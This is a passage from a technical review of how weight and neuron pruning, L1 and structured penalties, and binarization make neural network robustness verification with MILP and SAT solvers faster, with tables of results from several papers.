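These contributions depend on the order of the steps. Without the L1 penalty, fewer weights would lie below 0.001, and pruning small weights would probably save less. Xiao and colleagues did not test the pruning steps separately. Each row describes a single network, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

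### Adversarial training as a kind of L1 penalty

Adversarial training was already in place in every row, and Xiao and colleagues argue that it encourages sparse weights by itself. For a linear classifier the argument is short. Let the margin by which the correct class beats a rival be

m(x) = w·x + b,

where w is the difference between the two classes' weights. An attacker adds a perturbation δ in which no coordinate is larger than ε. The margin changes by w·δ, and

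|w·δ| ≤ Σ|wⱼ|·|δⱼ| ≤ ε·Σ|wⱼ| = ε‖w‖₁.

This bound is a case of Hölder's inequality. The attacker can reach it by setting δⱼ = −ε when wⱼ is positive and δⱼ = +ε when wⱼ is negative, as long as the pixels stay within their legal range. The worst-case margin is therefore m(x) − ε‖w‖₁. Training on worst-case images favors a small L1 norm, as an L1 penalty does.

For example, the weight vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same Euclidean length, but their L1 norms are 1 and 2. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can reduce the margin by 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The classifier that uses one input is therefore harder to attack than the one that uses all four.

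This is not quite equivalent to L1 regularization, as Xiao and colleagues call it, because here the norm is inside the loss. Once an image has a large worst-case margin, its loss is almost flat, so its gradient has little effect on the weights. An ordinary L1 penalty pushes the weights toward zero with the same strength throughout training.

In a ReLU network the argument holds only locally, where no neuron switches on or off. There the network is linear, and its gradient with respect to the input takes the place of w, so adversarial training should shrink the L1 norm of this gradient. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) confirms this for networks trained against attacks with a limit on each pixel, whose gradients had a much lower L1 norm and more components near zero. Neither weight decay, which penalizes squared weights, nor training against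 attacks of limited Euclidean length made the gradients sparser. The Euclidean result fits the derivation, since a Euclidean limit on δ leads to a penalty on the Euclidean length of w.

But a gradient can be small even when the weights are not. Suppose a pixel feeds two active neurons with weights of 1 each, and the next layer subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. The pixel has no effect on the result, so adversarial training creates no pressure to change these weights. The verifier must still allow for the pixel's full effect on each neuron, either of which may be unstable.

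Xiao and colleagues observed sparse layers after adversarial training, but the network trained only this way still had 1,518 unstable neurons. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* that adversarial training typically makes networks more robust without making them easier to verify.

### Larger perturbations and colour images

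Xiao and colleagues applied the full recipe to digits at larger ε and to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. For CIFAR-10 they halved the L1 constant. They trained a separate network for each ε.

| Dataset and ε | Test accuracy | Provable adversarial accuracy | Timed out | Unstable neurons | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% | 91.58% | 2.9% | 278 | 6.4 s |
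| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% | 86.45% | 4.3% | 198 | 9.4 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% | 77.99% | 5.8% | 161 | 11.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% | 45.53% | 4.7% | 360 | 21.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% | 7.09% | 26.4% | 666 | 82.9 s |

At ε = 8/255, which allows each colour value to move by 8 of its 255 steps, the network still had 666 unstable neurons per image after both kinds of pruning, and the verifier proved only 7.09% of the images robust. The PGD attack failed on 31.28%, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere between 7.09% and 31.28%. Adding a separate loss term that rewards stable neurons raised provable accuracy to 20.27%, but test accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

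Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons. Their rule for choosing the L1 constant also limits the method on CIFAR-10, because they allowed only a penalty that did not hurt test accuracy, and this leaves less room for a penalty on a network that already performs poorly.

In the digit rows, the number of unstable neurons falls from 278 to 161 as ε grows, but the solve time nearly doubles. A likely reason is that each remaining unstable neuron has a wider range, which makes the relaxed problem looser. The margins to be proved may also be smaller. Xiao and colleagues noticed that some images took a long time despite having few binary variables, and they left the explanation open.

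Certified training already did better on some of these tasks in 2018. The best certified networks in Xiao and colleagues' comparison reached 96.6% provable accuracy on digits at ε = 0.1, and 35.2% on CIFAR-10 at slightly less than 8/255. But certified training builds one proof method into the loss, and the resulting networks may do badly when verified with another. The L1 penalty and the pruning steps can be added to any training procedure.

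### Later use and criticism

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) still uses parts of the recipe. It combines adversarial training with an L1 penalty of 0.0001, prunes small weights, and cites Xiao and colleagues' results as the reason.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, object that sparse weights need not make neurons inactive or stable, especially in convolutional networks. They wrongly describe the networks in Xiao and colleagues' experiments as fully connected, although those networks had convolutional layers. Their objection holds for small-weight pruning, which did not change the number of unstable neurons, but the L1 penalty reduced that number threefold in a convolutional network.

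Chen and colleagues propose a more flexible version of ReLU pruning. They pick neurons that are unstable for many images but matter little to the classification, and replace each ReLU with a line a·g + b, where g is the pre-activation. Further training then adjusts a and b to recover accuracy. Xiao and colleagues' two replacements are special cases, since a = b = 0 replaces the neuron with zero and a = 1, b = 0 passes the pre-activation on. With this method, networks with at least 17 million parameters reached 32.30% provable accuracy at ε = 8/255. Chen and colleagues also used much larger networks and a newer verifier, α,β-CROWN, so the improvement over 7.09% is not due to the method alone.

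Tsay objects that an L1 penalty treats every weight alike, even though a weight in an early layer can widen the bounds of every later layer and one in the last layer widens only the output. He therefore penalizes the width of the neuron bounds directly. On a five-layer surrogate with 250 neurons, the solver did not finish within 30 minutes without any penalty. It took 1,042 seconds with the weakest L1 penalty and 3.8 seconds with the weakest width penalty, which left 94 unstable neurons instead of 204. L1 penalties also reduced accuracy, and the squared errors of some of the deepest networks became more than 100 times larger. The comparison is somewhat unfair to L1, because Tsay averaged the width penalty over the neurons but did not divide the L1 penalty by the number of weights, so the same constant gives L1 a stronger penalty. He also tested only surrogates, not classifiers.

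*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that methods like these do not verify the original network. This does not matter if the pruned network is the one that will be deployed, but Plate and colleagues note that training a new network to make verification easier is not always possible.

A proof about the deployed network can still be wrong because of errors in the verifier's arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that violated robustness claims made by an exact verifier, because the verifier had not properly accounted for rounding. Pruning small weights may reduce one source of these errors by removing very small coefficients, but it does not make the solver's arithmetic exact.

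## Removing neurons compared with removing weights

In Xiao and colleagues' digit classifier, zeroing small weights barely changed the number of unstable neurons. Deleting an unstable neuron always removes a binary variable, so it should help an exact verifier more. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) compared the two directly by running several verifiers on small image classifiers pruned each way.

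### The two algorithms

Their neuron pruning relies on batch normalization, a step between a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU. During training, this step shifts and rescales the weighted sum so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over each batch of examples. It then multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds a shift β, and the network learns both numbers. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train the network with an L1 penalty on the scales, λ·Σ|γ|, instead of on the weights.
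2. Rank the neurons by the size of their scales and choose a cutoff, such as the smallest 75%.
3. Delete every neuron below the cutoff, with all its incoming and outgoing weights.
4. Fine-tune the smaller network.

The recipe comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, who wanted image classifiers that needed less memory and computation. They point out that ordinary training rarely leaves all of a neuron's weights close to zero, which makes it hard to choose neurons to delete by their weights. The scale is a single number for each neuron, and because normalization has already given every weighted sum the same variance, it determines how much the neuron's pre-activation varies from input to input. It is still an imperfect measure of importance, because large weights in the next layer can compensate for a small scale.

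Liu, Li and colleagues deleted 70% of the channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) from one large CIFAR-10 classifier. After fine-tuning, the pruned network had a test error of 6.20%, compared with 6.34% for the original.

Their weight pruning is ordinary magnitude pruning followed by fine-tuning, with no penalty on the scales. Every neuron stays unless it loses all its incoming or outgoing weights.

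### Folding batch normalization into the weights

A verifier does not need separate constraints for batch normalization. After training, the mean μ and variance σ² are fixed numbers, so normalization is just a multiplication and an addition. For a neuron with weights w and bias b,

γ·(w·x + b − μ)/√(σ² + η) + β = w′·x + b′,

where η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a = γ/√(σ² + η), the new weights and bias are

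w′ = a·w and b′ = a·(b − μ) + β.

For example, if w = (0.8, −0.4), b = 0.1, μ = 0.5, γ = 0.5, β = 0.2 and √(σ² + η) = 2, then a = 0.25, the folded weights are (0.2, −0.1), and the folded bias is 0.1. At x = (1, 1), the original weighted sum is 0.5, which normalization turns into 0.2. The folded neuron also gives 0.2.

Folding leaves the network's output unchanged apart from rounding. The verifier then sees only weighted sums and ReLUs.

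### What the exact verifiers solved

Guidotti and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. Their smaller networks had three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons, and the larger ones had three of 128, 64 and 32. They ran each verifier on robustness queries at ε = 0.1 for 20 images, or 19 for Marabou, with a limit of 600 seconds per query.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, splits ReLUs into cases. MIPVerify is Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier. ERAN, from ETH Zurich, has an exact mode and a faster incomplete mode. The table shows how many queries each exact verifier solved on the smaller MNIST network.

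| | Unpruned | 90% of weights removed | 75% of neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou (19 queries) | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| MIPVerify (20 queries) | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| ERAN, exact mode (20 queries) | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Weights left | 52,896 | 5,290 | 9,624 |
| Hidden neurons left | 112 | 112 | 27 |

Both kinds of pruning helped, but all three verifiers did better on the network with fewer neurons, even though it kept almost twice as many weights. The first layer holds 9,408 of that network's 9,624 weights, because each of the 12 remaining neurons there has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel.

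One caption in the paper lists the pruning rates of 0.75 and 0.8 under the wrong experimental setting. The counts confirm the rates used here, since 27 of 112 neurons is about a quarter and 5,290 of 52,896 weights is a tenth.

No verifier could solve a single query on one of Guidotti and colleagues' networks with only 112 hidden neurons, but Tjeng and colleagues solved most of their queries on a network with 500. Training and depth may explain the difference. Tjeng and colleagues' network had been trained to resist perturbations, whereas neither of Guidotti and colleagues' algorithms includes such training. Guidotti and colleagues' networks also had three hidden layers instead of one, so loose bounds could build up over more layers.

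### Counting integer variables

The Gurobi solver records the number of integer variables in each problem, which here are the binary variables for the ReLUs. In Guidotti and colleagues' logs, the neuron-pruned network had fewer than a quarter as many of these variables as the weight-pruned one. If every neuron were unstable, 27 neurons would allow about 134 million on-off combinations, and 112 would allow about 5 × 10³³.

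Removing 90% of the weights reduces the number of integer variables much less than removing neurons does. If the zeros fell at random, about 14 of the 112 neurons would lose all their incoming or all their outgoing weights. Nearly all of these would lose the outgoing ones, because the later layers are narrow. For example, a third-layer neuron feeds only the ten class scores, so it would have about a 35% chance of losing all ten weights. Magnitude pruning does not place zeros at random, but it would have to concentrate them heavily to disconnect 85 neurons, the number that neuron pruning deleted. The improvement from zero solved queries to 5, 8 and 14 therefore probably also came from tighter bounds and a smaller linear program.

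The logs also cover a network that Guidotti and colleagues trained with the L1 penalty but did not prune. Even with all its neurons, it too had fewer than a quarter as many integer variables as the weight-pruned network, so the penalty alone could make most neurons stable.

The folding formula suggests why. Around an input x, a first-layer neuron's pre-activation is centred on a·(w·x + b − μ) + β and can move by up to ε·|a|·‖w‖₁ in either direction. Shrinking γ shrinks a, which reduces the movement and the a·(w·x + b − μ) term but leaves β unchanged. Suppose w·x + b − μ = 0.3, ‖w‖₁ = 8, β = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. With a = 1, the range is [−0.3, 1.3], so the neuron is unstable. With a = 0.1, the range is [0.15, 0.31], so the neuron is stably active. An L1 penalty on ordinary weights lacks this direct effect because the bias can shrink along with the weights.

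The neuron-pruned and weight-pruned networks differed in their training as well as in what was deleted, which complicates comparing them. A cleaner experiment would train both networks with the same penalty on the scales, then remove neurons from one and weights from the other.

### Why the order reverses for an incomplete verifier

In its incomplete mode, ERAN took 0.23 seconds on the weight-pruned network, 0.40 seconds on the neuron-pruned one and 2.12 seconds on the unpruned one. The exact verifiers, by contrast, were faster on the neuron-pruned network than on the weight-pruned one.

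An incomplete verifier of this kind passes bounds through the layers once and does not branch, so an unstable neuron adds little to its running time. Most of the work is multiplying bounds by weights, and the times are roughly proportional to the number of weights. The three networks have weight counts in the ratio 1 : 1.8 : 10 and times in the ratio 1 : 1.7 : 9.2.

The weight-pruned network was faster to verify in all six of Guidotti and colleagues' MNIST comparisons, but not in all the Fashion-MNIST ones. ERAN evidently saved time by skipping scattered zeros, which verifiers that use dense multiplication on a GPU would not do. The times do not measure how often the incomplete verifier proved robustness.

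### Numerical failures

Some queries ended because of numerical problems in both Marabou and Gurobi, and Guidotti and colleagues link these problems to sparse weight matrices. They counted these failures as timeouts, so the number of solved queries partly depends on how well each program handles numerically difficult coefficients.

This is surprising because Tjeng and colleagues had hoped that pruning would improve numerical conditioning. An exact zero causes no rounding error, since the term drops out. Values near zero are more likely to cause numerical problems, and the L1 penalty produces many of them. Bui, Xue and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* that the usual training method pushes unimportant scales near zero but makes hardly any of them exactly zero.

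Folding then multiplies all of a neuron's incoming weights by its tiny scale. With a scale of a = 0.0000001, a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.000000001, while other neurons may have weights near 1. Gurobi advises users to keep matrix coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other, and these two weights differ by nine.

Guidotti and colleagues do not give this explanation, and it applies best to their network that was trained with the penalty but not pruned. Neuron pruning deletes the neurons with the smallest scales, so it should remove the worst coefficients. Weight pruning removes small weights, but folding afterwards can create new small coefficients.

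Bui and colleagues offer a possible remedy. Their training method keeps a second copy of the scales and repeatedly applies soft thresholding to it, which reduces each absolute value by a fixed amount, or to zero if it is smaller than that amount. A penalty term keeps the two copies close together. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, an average of 4,105 of 5,504 scales ended at exactly zero, and deleting the corresponding channels did not change the accuracy. They did not test the method on verification.

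### How far to trust 20 queries

Guidotti and colleagues selected images according to the outcome of an adversarial attack. This is a reasonable way to get a useful mix of queries, but the share solved is then not an estimate of provable adversarial accuracy on the test set. When an attack has succeeded, a counterexample exists and the verifier only has to find one, whereas after a failed attack it may have to rule out the entire region, which usually takes longer. A different mix of the two could therefore change the number solved even on the same network.

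Twenty queries are enough to show a large difference, though. If the two pruned networks were equally hard to verify and the queries were drawn at random, gaps as wide as Marabou's and MIPVerify's would each occur in fewer than one in 800 samples. ERAN's gap of six would occur in about one in 50. The three results are not independent, because all three programs examined the same networks. Another training run could produce a network that is easier or harder to verify, and testing more images would not show this variation.

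The pruning rates were not matched for accuracy either. Removing 90% of the weights and removing 75% of the neurons are different interventions, and a fair choice between them depends on how much accuracy the network loses with each.

### Pruning neurons before building a MILP

Cacciola, Frangioni and Lodi (2023), in *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks for Constraints Learning*, argue that deleting neurons is the best way to compress a network that will be embedded in a MILP. Quantization, which restricts the weights to a small set of values, saves memory but does not reduce the number of variables or constraints in the MILP.

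Cacciola and colleagues also give a reason specific to Gurobi. Since version 10.0.1, the solver can recognize a block of constraints as a ReLU network and then tighten the neuron bounds by solving an optimization problem for each one. They expect the scattered zeros left by removing weights to keep the solver from recognizing the block, so it would skip this step. Removing neurons leaves an ordinary, smaller network that the solver can still recognize.

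Their method adds a penalty called structured perspective regularization (SPR) to the training loss. It comes from an exact formulation of pruning, with a binary variable for keeping or dropping each neuron, which they relax and simplify. The resulting penalty depends on the size of a neuron's whole weight vector W:

- For a neuron with large weights, it is α‖W‖₂² + (1 − α), an ordinary penalty on squared weights plus a fixed charge for keeping the neuron.
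- For a neuron with small weights that are fairly even in size, it is 2√(α(1 − α))·‖W‖₂. This pulls the whole vector towards zero with constant strength, even when it is already short.

A third formula covers the cases in between, and α sets the balance between the fixed charge and the penalty on size. L1 regularization penalizes each weight separately, so a neuron can lose most of its weights and still need a binary variable. SPR encourages all of a neuron's weights to go to zero together. After 50 passes through the training data, Cacciola and colleagues removed neurons whose weights were all below a threshold, then fine-tuned for ten more passes.

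They tested the method on fully connected MNIST classifiers. Gurobi had up to 1,800 seconds to search for a changed image on which the second most likely class would beat the correct one. They repeated each experiment three times.

| Hidden layers | Neurons before | Neurons after | Time unpruned | Time pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 50 | 100 | 72–82 | 8–21 s | 2–4 s |
| 2 layers of 100 | 200 | 141–149 | 35–39 s | 16–18 s |
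| 2 layers of 200 | 400 | 199–201 | 782 s and two timeouts | 19–28 s |
| 6 layers of 100 | 600 | 302–357 | 475 s, 818 s and one timeout | 44–231 s |

The paper's text reports two timeouts for the unpruned six-layer network, but its table shows only one. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly in the two-layer networks, while average accuracy fell from 97.7% to 97.4% in the six-layer ones.

These times are for a perturbation limit of Δ = 5. As printed, the constraints let every pixel change by up to Δ, which would allow any image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The limit probably applies to the total change across all pixels, since none of the unpruned problems that Gurobi finished at Δ = 5 had a counterexample.

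Cacciola and colleagues describe the speedup from removing neurons as exponential. Their largest speedups came with much smaller searches. For the networks with two layers of 200 neurons, Gurobi explored between 59,000 and 425,000 subproblems before pruning and at most 3,600 afterwards. For those with two layers of 100, pruning removed more than a quarter of the neurons, but Gurobi explored about 3,000 subproblems both before and after, while the solving time fell by more than half. That speedup must have come from subproblems that were quicker to solve or from faster preparation.

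At Δ = 20, Gurobi found a counterexample for every pruned network within 130 seconds, and each was also a counterexample for the corresponding unpruned network. When run directly on the unpruned six-layer networks, Gurobi found none in half an hour. On the smallest networks, solving times differed only slightly, and in one run the pruned network took longer, at 2.7 seconds compared with 1.9 for the unpruned one.

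Even when the experiment rules out the second most likely class, it does not prove robustness, because one of the other eight could still win. Cacciola and colleagues also did not run a weight-pruned network, so they did not test their claim that removing neurons works better than removing weights.

### Comparing speed at similar accuracy

Lastrucci and colleagues tested this on their large collection of surrogate networks. They compared weight pruning, neuron pruning by the size of each neuron's incoming weights, and neuron pruning with SPR. The table shows the range across six architectures fitted to a test function.

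| Method | Share removed | Integer variables removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 80% of weights | 13–32% |
| Weight pruning | 90% of weights | 24–45% |
| Weight pruning | 99% of weights | 61–98% |
| Neuron pruning | 60% of neurons | 56–61% |
| Neuron pruning | 90% of neurons | 89–93% |
| Neuron pruning with SPR | 60% of neurons | 63–74% |
| Neuron pruning with SPR | 90% of neurons | 90–95% |

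Deleting 60% of the neurons in every hidden layer removes 84% of the weights between hidden layers, because a weight remains only if both neurons it connects remain. Weight pruning at a comparable rate removes far fewer integer variables, as it did for Guidotti and colleagues. Weight pruning removes the most integer variables in narrow layers, where each neuron has few inputs to lose.

It makes no difference whether the pruned neurons are deleted or left in the network with all their weights set to zero. In one set of tests at 60% neuron pruning, the version with zeros had 2,528 constraints and the one with the neurons deleted had 1,022. Gurobi's preprocessing reduced both to the same problem, with about 757 constraints, in under 0.1 seconds.

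For the largest networks, with about 200,000 parameters, SPR made the problem solvable within two hours after removing 60% of the neurons. To achieve the same, neuron pruning by magnitude had to remove 80% of the neurons, and weight pruning had to remove 99% of the weights. SPR also shrank the average width of the neuron bounds by up to ten orders of magnitude with 60% of the neurons removed. As with the penalty on scales, much of the benefit seems to come from training the network to rely on fewer neurons, not just from deleting them.

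However, removing more integer variables does not always give a better result, because accuracy also matters. Lastrucci and colleagues looked for the networks that no other network of the same shape and size beat on both error and solve time. Almost all of these came from weight pruning or SPR, and few came from neuron pruning by magnitude. For the chemical plant model, most came from weight pruning. Weight-pruned networks were also much faster to solve than dense ones despite their scattered zeros, which weakens the argument about Gurobi's network detection.

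Pham and colleagues also got mixed results when they searched pruned copies of image classifiers for counterexamples. At pruning rates up to 50%, removing neurons sped up the search more often than removing weights did, but it led to more timeouts at every rate.

Lastrucci and colleagues' surrogates are probably better suited to weight pruning than image classifiers are. Both of their problems have only two inputs, so removing two weights disconnects a first-layer neuron from the input, whereas in Guidotti and colleagues' networks it would take 784.

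## Sparse binarized networks and SAT solvers

Zeroing a weight in a ReLU network shrinks the linear program but usually doesn't remove any binary variables. In a binarized network, whose weights and activations take only two values, each neuron becomes a logical constraint, and every zeroed weight shortens it. Sparsity can therefore save more time than in a ReLU network, though the savings depend on which layers the zeros are in.

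### From a neuron to a cardinality constraint

The weights of a binarized network are −1 or +1. Each hidden neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum plus bias is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. These networks need little memory and energy, so engineers use them on small devices. They are also suited to analysis by SAT solvers, which take a formula over true/false variables and either find values that make it true or prove that there are none.

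*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gave the first exact translation of a deep neural network into a Boolean formula. To check robustness, the verifier adds the conditions that the input lies in the permitted region and that the network mislabels it, so any solution is a counterexample. The solver works with exact bits, so it avoids the rounding errors that can invalidate proofs about ReLU networks.

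The translation relies on literals, which are variables or their negations. An input x with weight +1 adds x to the sum. With weight −1 it adds −x, which equals (¬x) − 1, because ¬x is 1 − x. If m of a neuron's n weights are negative and its bias is b, the neuron's output y therefore satisfies

y ⇔ (at least k of the n literals are true), where k = m − b, rounded up.

A binarized neuron acts as a cardinality constraint. For example, a neuron with eight inputs, weights (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1) and bias −1 is on when at least 4 of the literals x1, x2, ¬x3, x4, ¬x5, x6, ¬x7 and x8 are true. Zeroing the last five weights reduces this condition to at least 2 of x1, x2 and ¬x3 being true.

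Ordinary SAT solvers accept only clauses, which are lists of literals of which at least one must be true. Written out directly, the eight-input neuron needs 126 clauses and the three-input neuron needs 6. For larger neurons, verifiers add helper variables that count. One common encoding, the sequential counter, defines r(i, j) as true when at least j of the first i literals are true, so that

r(i, j) ⇔ r(i−1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1)).

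This takes n·k helper variables, which is 32 for the eight-input neuron and 6 for the three-input one. A neuron with 500 inputs and k = 250 needs 125,000, but if pruning leaves it with 25 inputs and k = 12, it needs only 300.

Short constraints also let the solver draw conclusions sooner. It can determine the output of the three-input neuron once two literals agree, but it needs to know at least four literals for the eight-input neuron.

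### Training networks for a SAT solver

*In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests three changes to training. Binarized networks are normally trained with a real-valued copy of each weight, whose sign becomes the binary weight. The first change, ternary quantization, sets a weight to zero whenever its real-valued copy is closer to zero than a threshold. This happens at every training step, so the network adapts to its missing weights. The second change adds an L1 penalty. The third adapts Xiao and colleagues' loss term for stable neurons to binarized networks. A stable neuron here has a constant output, so the verifier can replace its constraint with a known bit.

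The networks had four hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. The formula sizes below are averages for perturbations of up to 5 grey levels out of 255.

| Training on MNIST | Test accuracy | Non-zero weights | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binarized | 96.5% | 623,000 | – | – |
| Ternary | 96.4% | 32,000 | 63,000 | 224,000 |
| Ternary + stability | 95.9% | 32,000 | 42,000 | 146,000 |
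| Ternary + L1 | 96.0% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Ternary + L1 + stability | 95.2% | 20,000 | 11,000 | 33,000 |

On one dataset, ternary quantization removed 95% of the weights and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. It raised accuracy by two points on Fashion-MNIST and by four points on a version of MNIST with backgrounds.

Most attempts to verify the dense binarized networks exceeded the 10-gigabyte memory limit while the program was still writing the formula. For the sparse networks, the solver settled at least 95% of the queries within 100 seconds in all but one setting. Sparsity therefore made verification feasible, but the speedup can't be calculated without a time for the dense networks.

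The L1 penalty helped a lot on MNIST and slightly on the other two datasets. The stability term made the solver another three to six times faster, but it could also make the network easier to attack. On MNIST with 5 grey levels, the solver found counterexamples for 13 of 100 images with ternary quantization and L1, and for 43 after Narodytska and colleagues added the stability term.

The L1 penalty removed 38% of the remaining MNIST weights but 91% of the clauses. Some of this difference is due to the counter encoding, whose size depends on n·k, but the location of the zeros probably mattered too.

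### Why the balance between layers matters

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, found that ternary quantization leaves convolutional layers much denser than fully connected ones. They proposed a learned mask, BinMask, which gives each weight W a second trainable number M:

effective weight = sign(W) if M ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Training starts with every value of M positive, so the network is dense at first. Weight decay then pulls these values towards zero, which removes the less important weights. With ternary quantization, a single number determines both a weight's sign and whether the weight exists. BinMask separates the two decisions and needs no threshold. Jia and Rinard later tested the mask on general tasks such as selecting input features in *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask* (2023), and concluded that this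 separation is a key part of why it works.

In 2020 they compared the two methods on a small network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, without adversarial training. They verified 40 images per network, with a limit of an hour each.

| Dataset and method | Total sparsity | Sparsity by layer | Mean solve time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ternary | 81% | 16%, 40%, 84%, 36% | 756 s | 97.59% |
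| MNIST, BinMask | 84% | 91%, 90%, 83%, 92% | 0.002 s | 97.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ternary | 82% | 16%, 48%, 84%, 23% | 0.267 s | 54.78% |
| CIFAR-10, BinMask | 79% | 84%, 85%, 79%, 87% | 0.003 s | 55.22% |

On CIFAR-10, the BinMask network was about 90 times faster to verify even though it had fewer zeros in total.

Total sparsity is a misleading guide to formula size because a convolutional layer reuses its weights at many positions in the image, and each position needs its own constraint. In the MNIST network, the third layer has 156,800 of the roughly 166,000 weights, so it almost determines total sparsity. The second layer has only 8,192 weights but uses each at 49 positions, which adds about 401,000 literals to the formula before pruning. Ternary quantization leaves about 241,000 of these, and BinMask leaves about 40,000. Over all four layers, the ternary network has more than four times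 as many literals as the BinMask network, though both keep a similar number of weights.

On MNIST, even the median time fell from 4.3 to 0.002 seconds, which a formula four times shorter does not fully explain. The average second-layer neuron has about 26 inputs instead of 154, so the solver probably has to guess far fewer values before it can determine an output. The two networks also behave differently. The solver proved 52% of the images robust for the BinMask network and none for the ternary one, with 15% undecided.

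### When balanced sparsity is not enough

On a larger network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, BinMask again spread the zeros more evenly but did not speed up verification. Jia and Rinard attribute the lack of speedup to the constants in the cardinality constraints, which have the form "at most b literals are true". The average b in these networks was above 100.

A neuron that checks whether at most b of its literals are true is more predictable when b is small. If 30 literals were independent coin flips, "at most 15 are true" would hold 57% of the time, but "at most 3 are true" would hold about four times in a million. The solver can also switch off a neuron with b = 3 as soon as it finds four true literals. Cardinality bound decay therefore penalizes every b above 5. The table shows the large MNIST network without adversarial training.

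| Method | Mean solve time | Timed out | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary | 2,522 s | 68% | 99.07% |
| BinMask | 2,595 s | 70% | 98.94% |
| Ternary + bound penalty | 886 s | 20% | 95.58% |
| BinMask + bound penalty | 0.66 s | 0% | 96.88% |

Neither BinMask nor the penalty was enough alone. The penalty reduced the average b to about 4 in both networks, but the largest b was still 146 in the ternary network, compared with 22 in the BinMask network. Evidently, a few neurons with a large b can keep a network hard to verify.

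The penalty reduces accuracy more than the zeroed weights do. On the large CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, it lowered test accuracy from 53.9% to between 35% and 41%, depending on the penalty's strength, although accuracy under attack rose from 15% to at least 24%.

### Separating the solver from the sparsity

All these times come from MiniSatCS, a version of the SAT solver MiniSat that Jia and Rinard modified to handle cardinality constraints directly. It counts how many of a constraint's literals are known to be true or false, instead of translating the constraint into clauses. If the neuron's output is known to be 1 and b literals are already true, the rest must be false. If more than b are true, the output must be 0.

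They ran four solvers on both of the small CIFAR-10 networks, which allows a direct comparison of the two effects.

| Solver | Ternary | BinMask | Speedup from BinMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSat, using clauses | 327 s | 3.98 s | 82× |
| Z3, a general solver | 412 s | 0.59 s | 698× |
| RoundingSat, using linear inequalities | 0.361 s | 0.081 s | 4× |
| MiniSatCS | 0.267 s | 0.003 s | about 90× |

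Balanced sparsity helped every solver. MiniSatCS was more than 1,000 times as fast as MiniSat on both networks, so the change of solver contributed more than the sparsity. RoundingSat was nearly as fast as MiniSatCS on the ternary network, which suggests that much of MiniSatCS's advantage comes from avoiding the translation into clauses.

On MNIST, sparsity mattered more than the choice of solver. Plain MiniSat took 2.2 seconds on the small BinMask network, while MiniSatCS took 756 seconds on the ternary one.

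These comparisons use only 40 images and one trained network per method. For both CIFAR-10 networks in the table, no image was provably robust, so the times mostly measure how quickly each solver finds counterexamples. The results could differ for proofs of robustness.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For their main results, Jia and Rinard combined adversarial training with BinMask, and added the bound penalty for the large networks. They compared the resulting networks with Xiao and colleagues' ReLU networks, which had the same architectures and were trained with the extra loss term for stable neurons. The times include building and solving.

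| Task and network size | Time, binarized | Time, ReLU | Provable accuracy, binarized / ReLU | Test accuracy, binarized / ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, small | 0.016 s | 5.5 s | 89.3% / 94.3% | 97.4% / 98.7% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, small | 0.015 s | 7.1 s | 66.4% / 80.7% | 94.3% / 97.3% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, large | 0.118 s | 204 s | 77.6% / 59.6% | 96.4% / 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, small | 0.027 s | 66 s | 26.1% / 45.9% | 46.6% / 61.1% |
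| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, small | 0.033 s | 61 s | 18.9% / 20.3% | 37.8% / 40.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, large | 0.178 s | 422 s | 22.6% / 19.8% | 35.0% / 42.8% |

The binarized networks were hundreds to thousands of times faster to verify, and no query timed out. Writing the formula took most of the remaining time, and a verifier could reuse part of the formula from one image to the next. The speedup combines the effects of binarization, sparsity, small constants and the new solver, so it does not measure the effect of sparsity alone.

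Jia and Rinard describe the provable accuracy of the binarized and ReLU networks as comparable in most cases. This overstates the binarized networks' results for the small networks on MNIST and for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the ReLU networks scored 5 to 20 percentage points higher. On the large MNIST network, the binarized version scored higher partly because 24% of the ReLU queries timed out.

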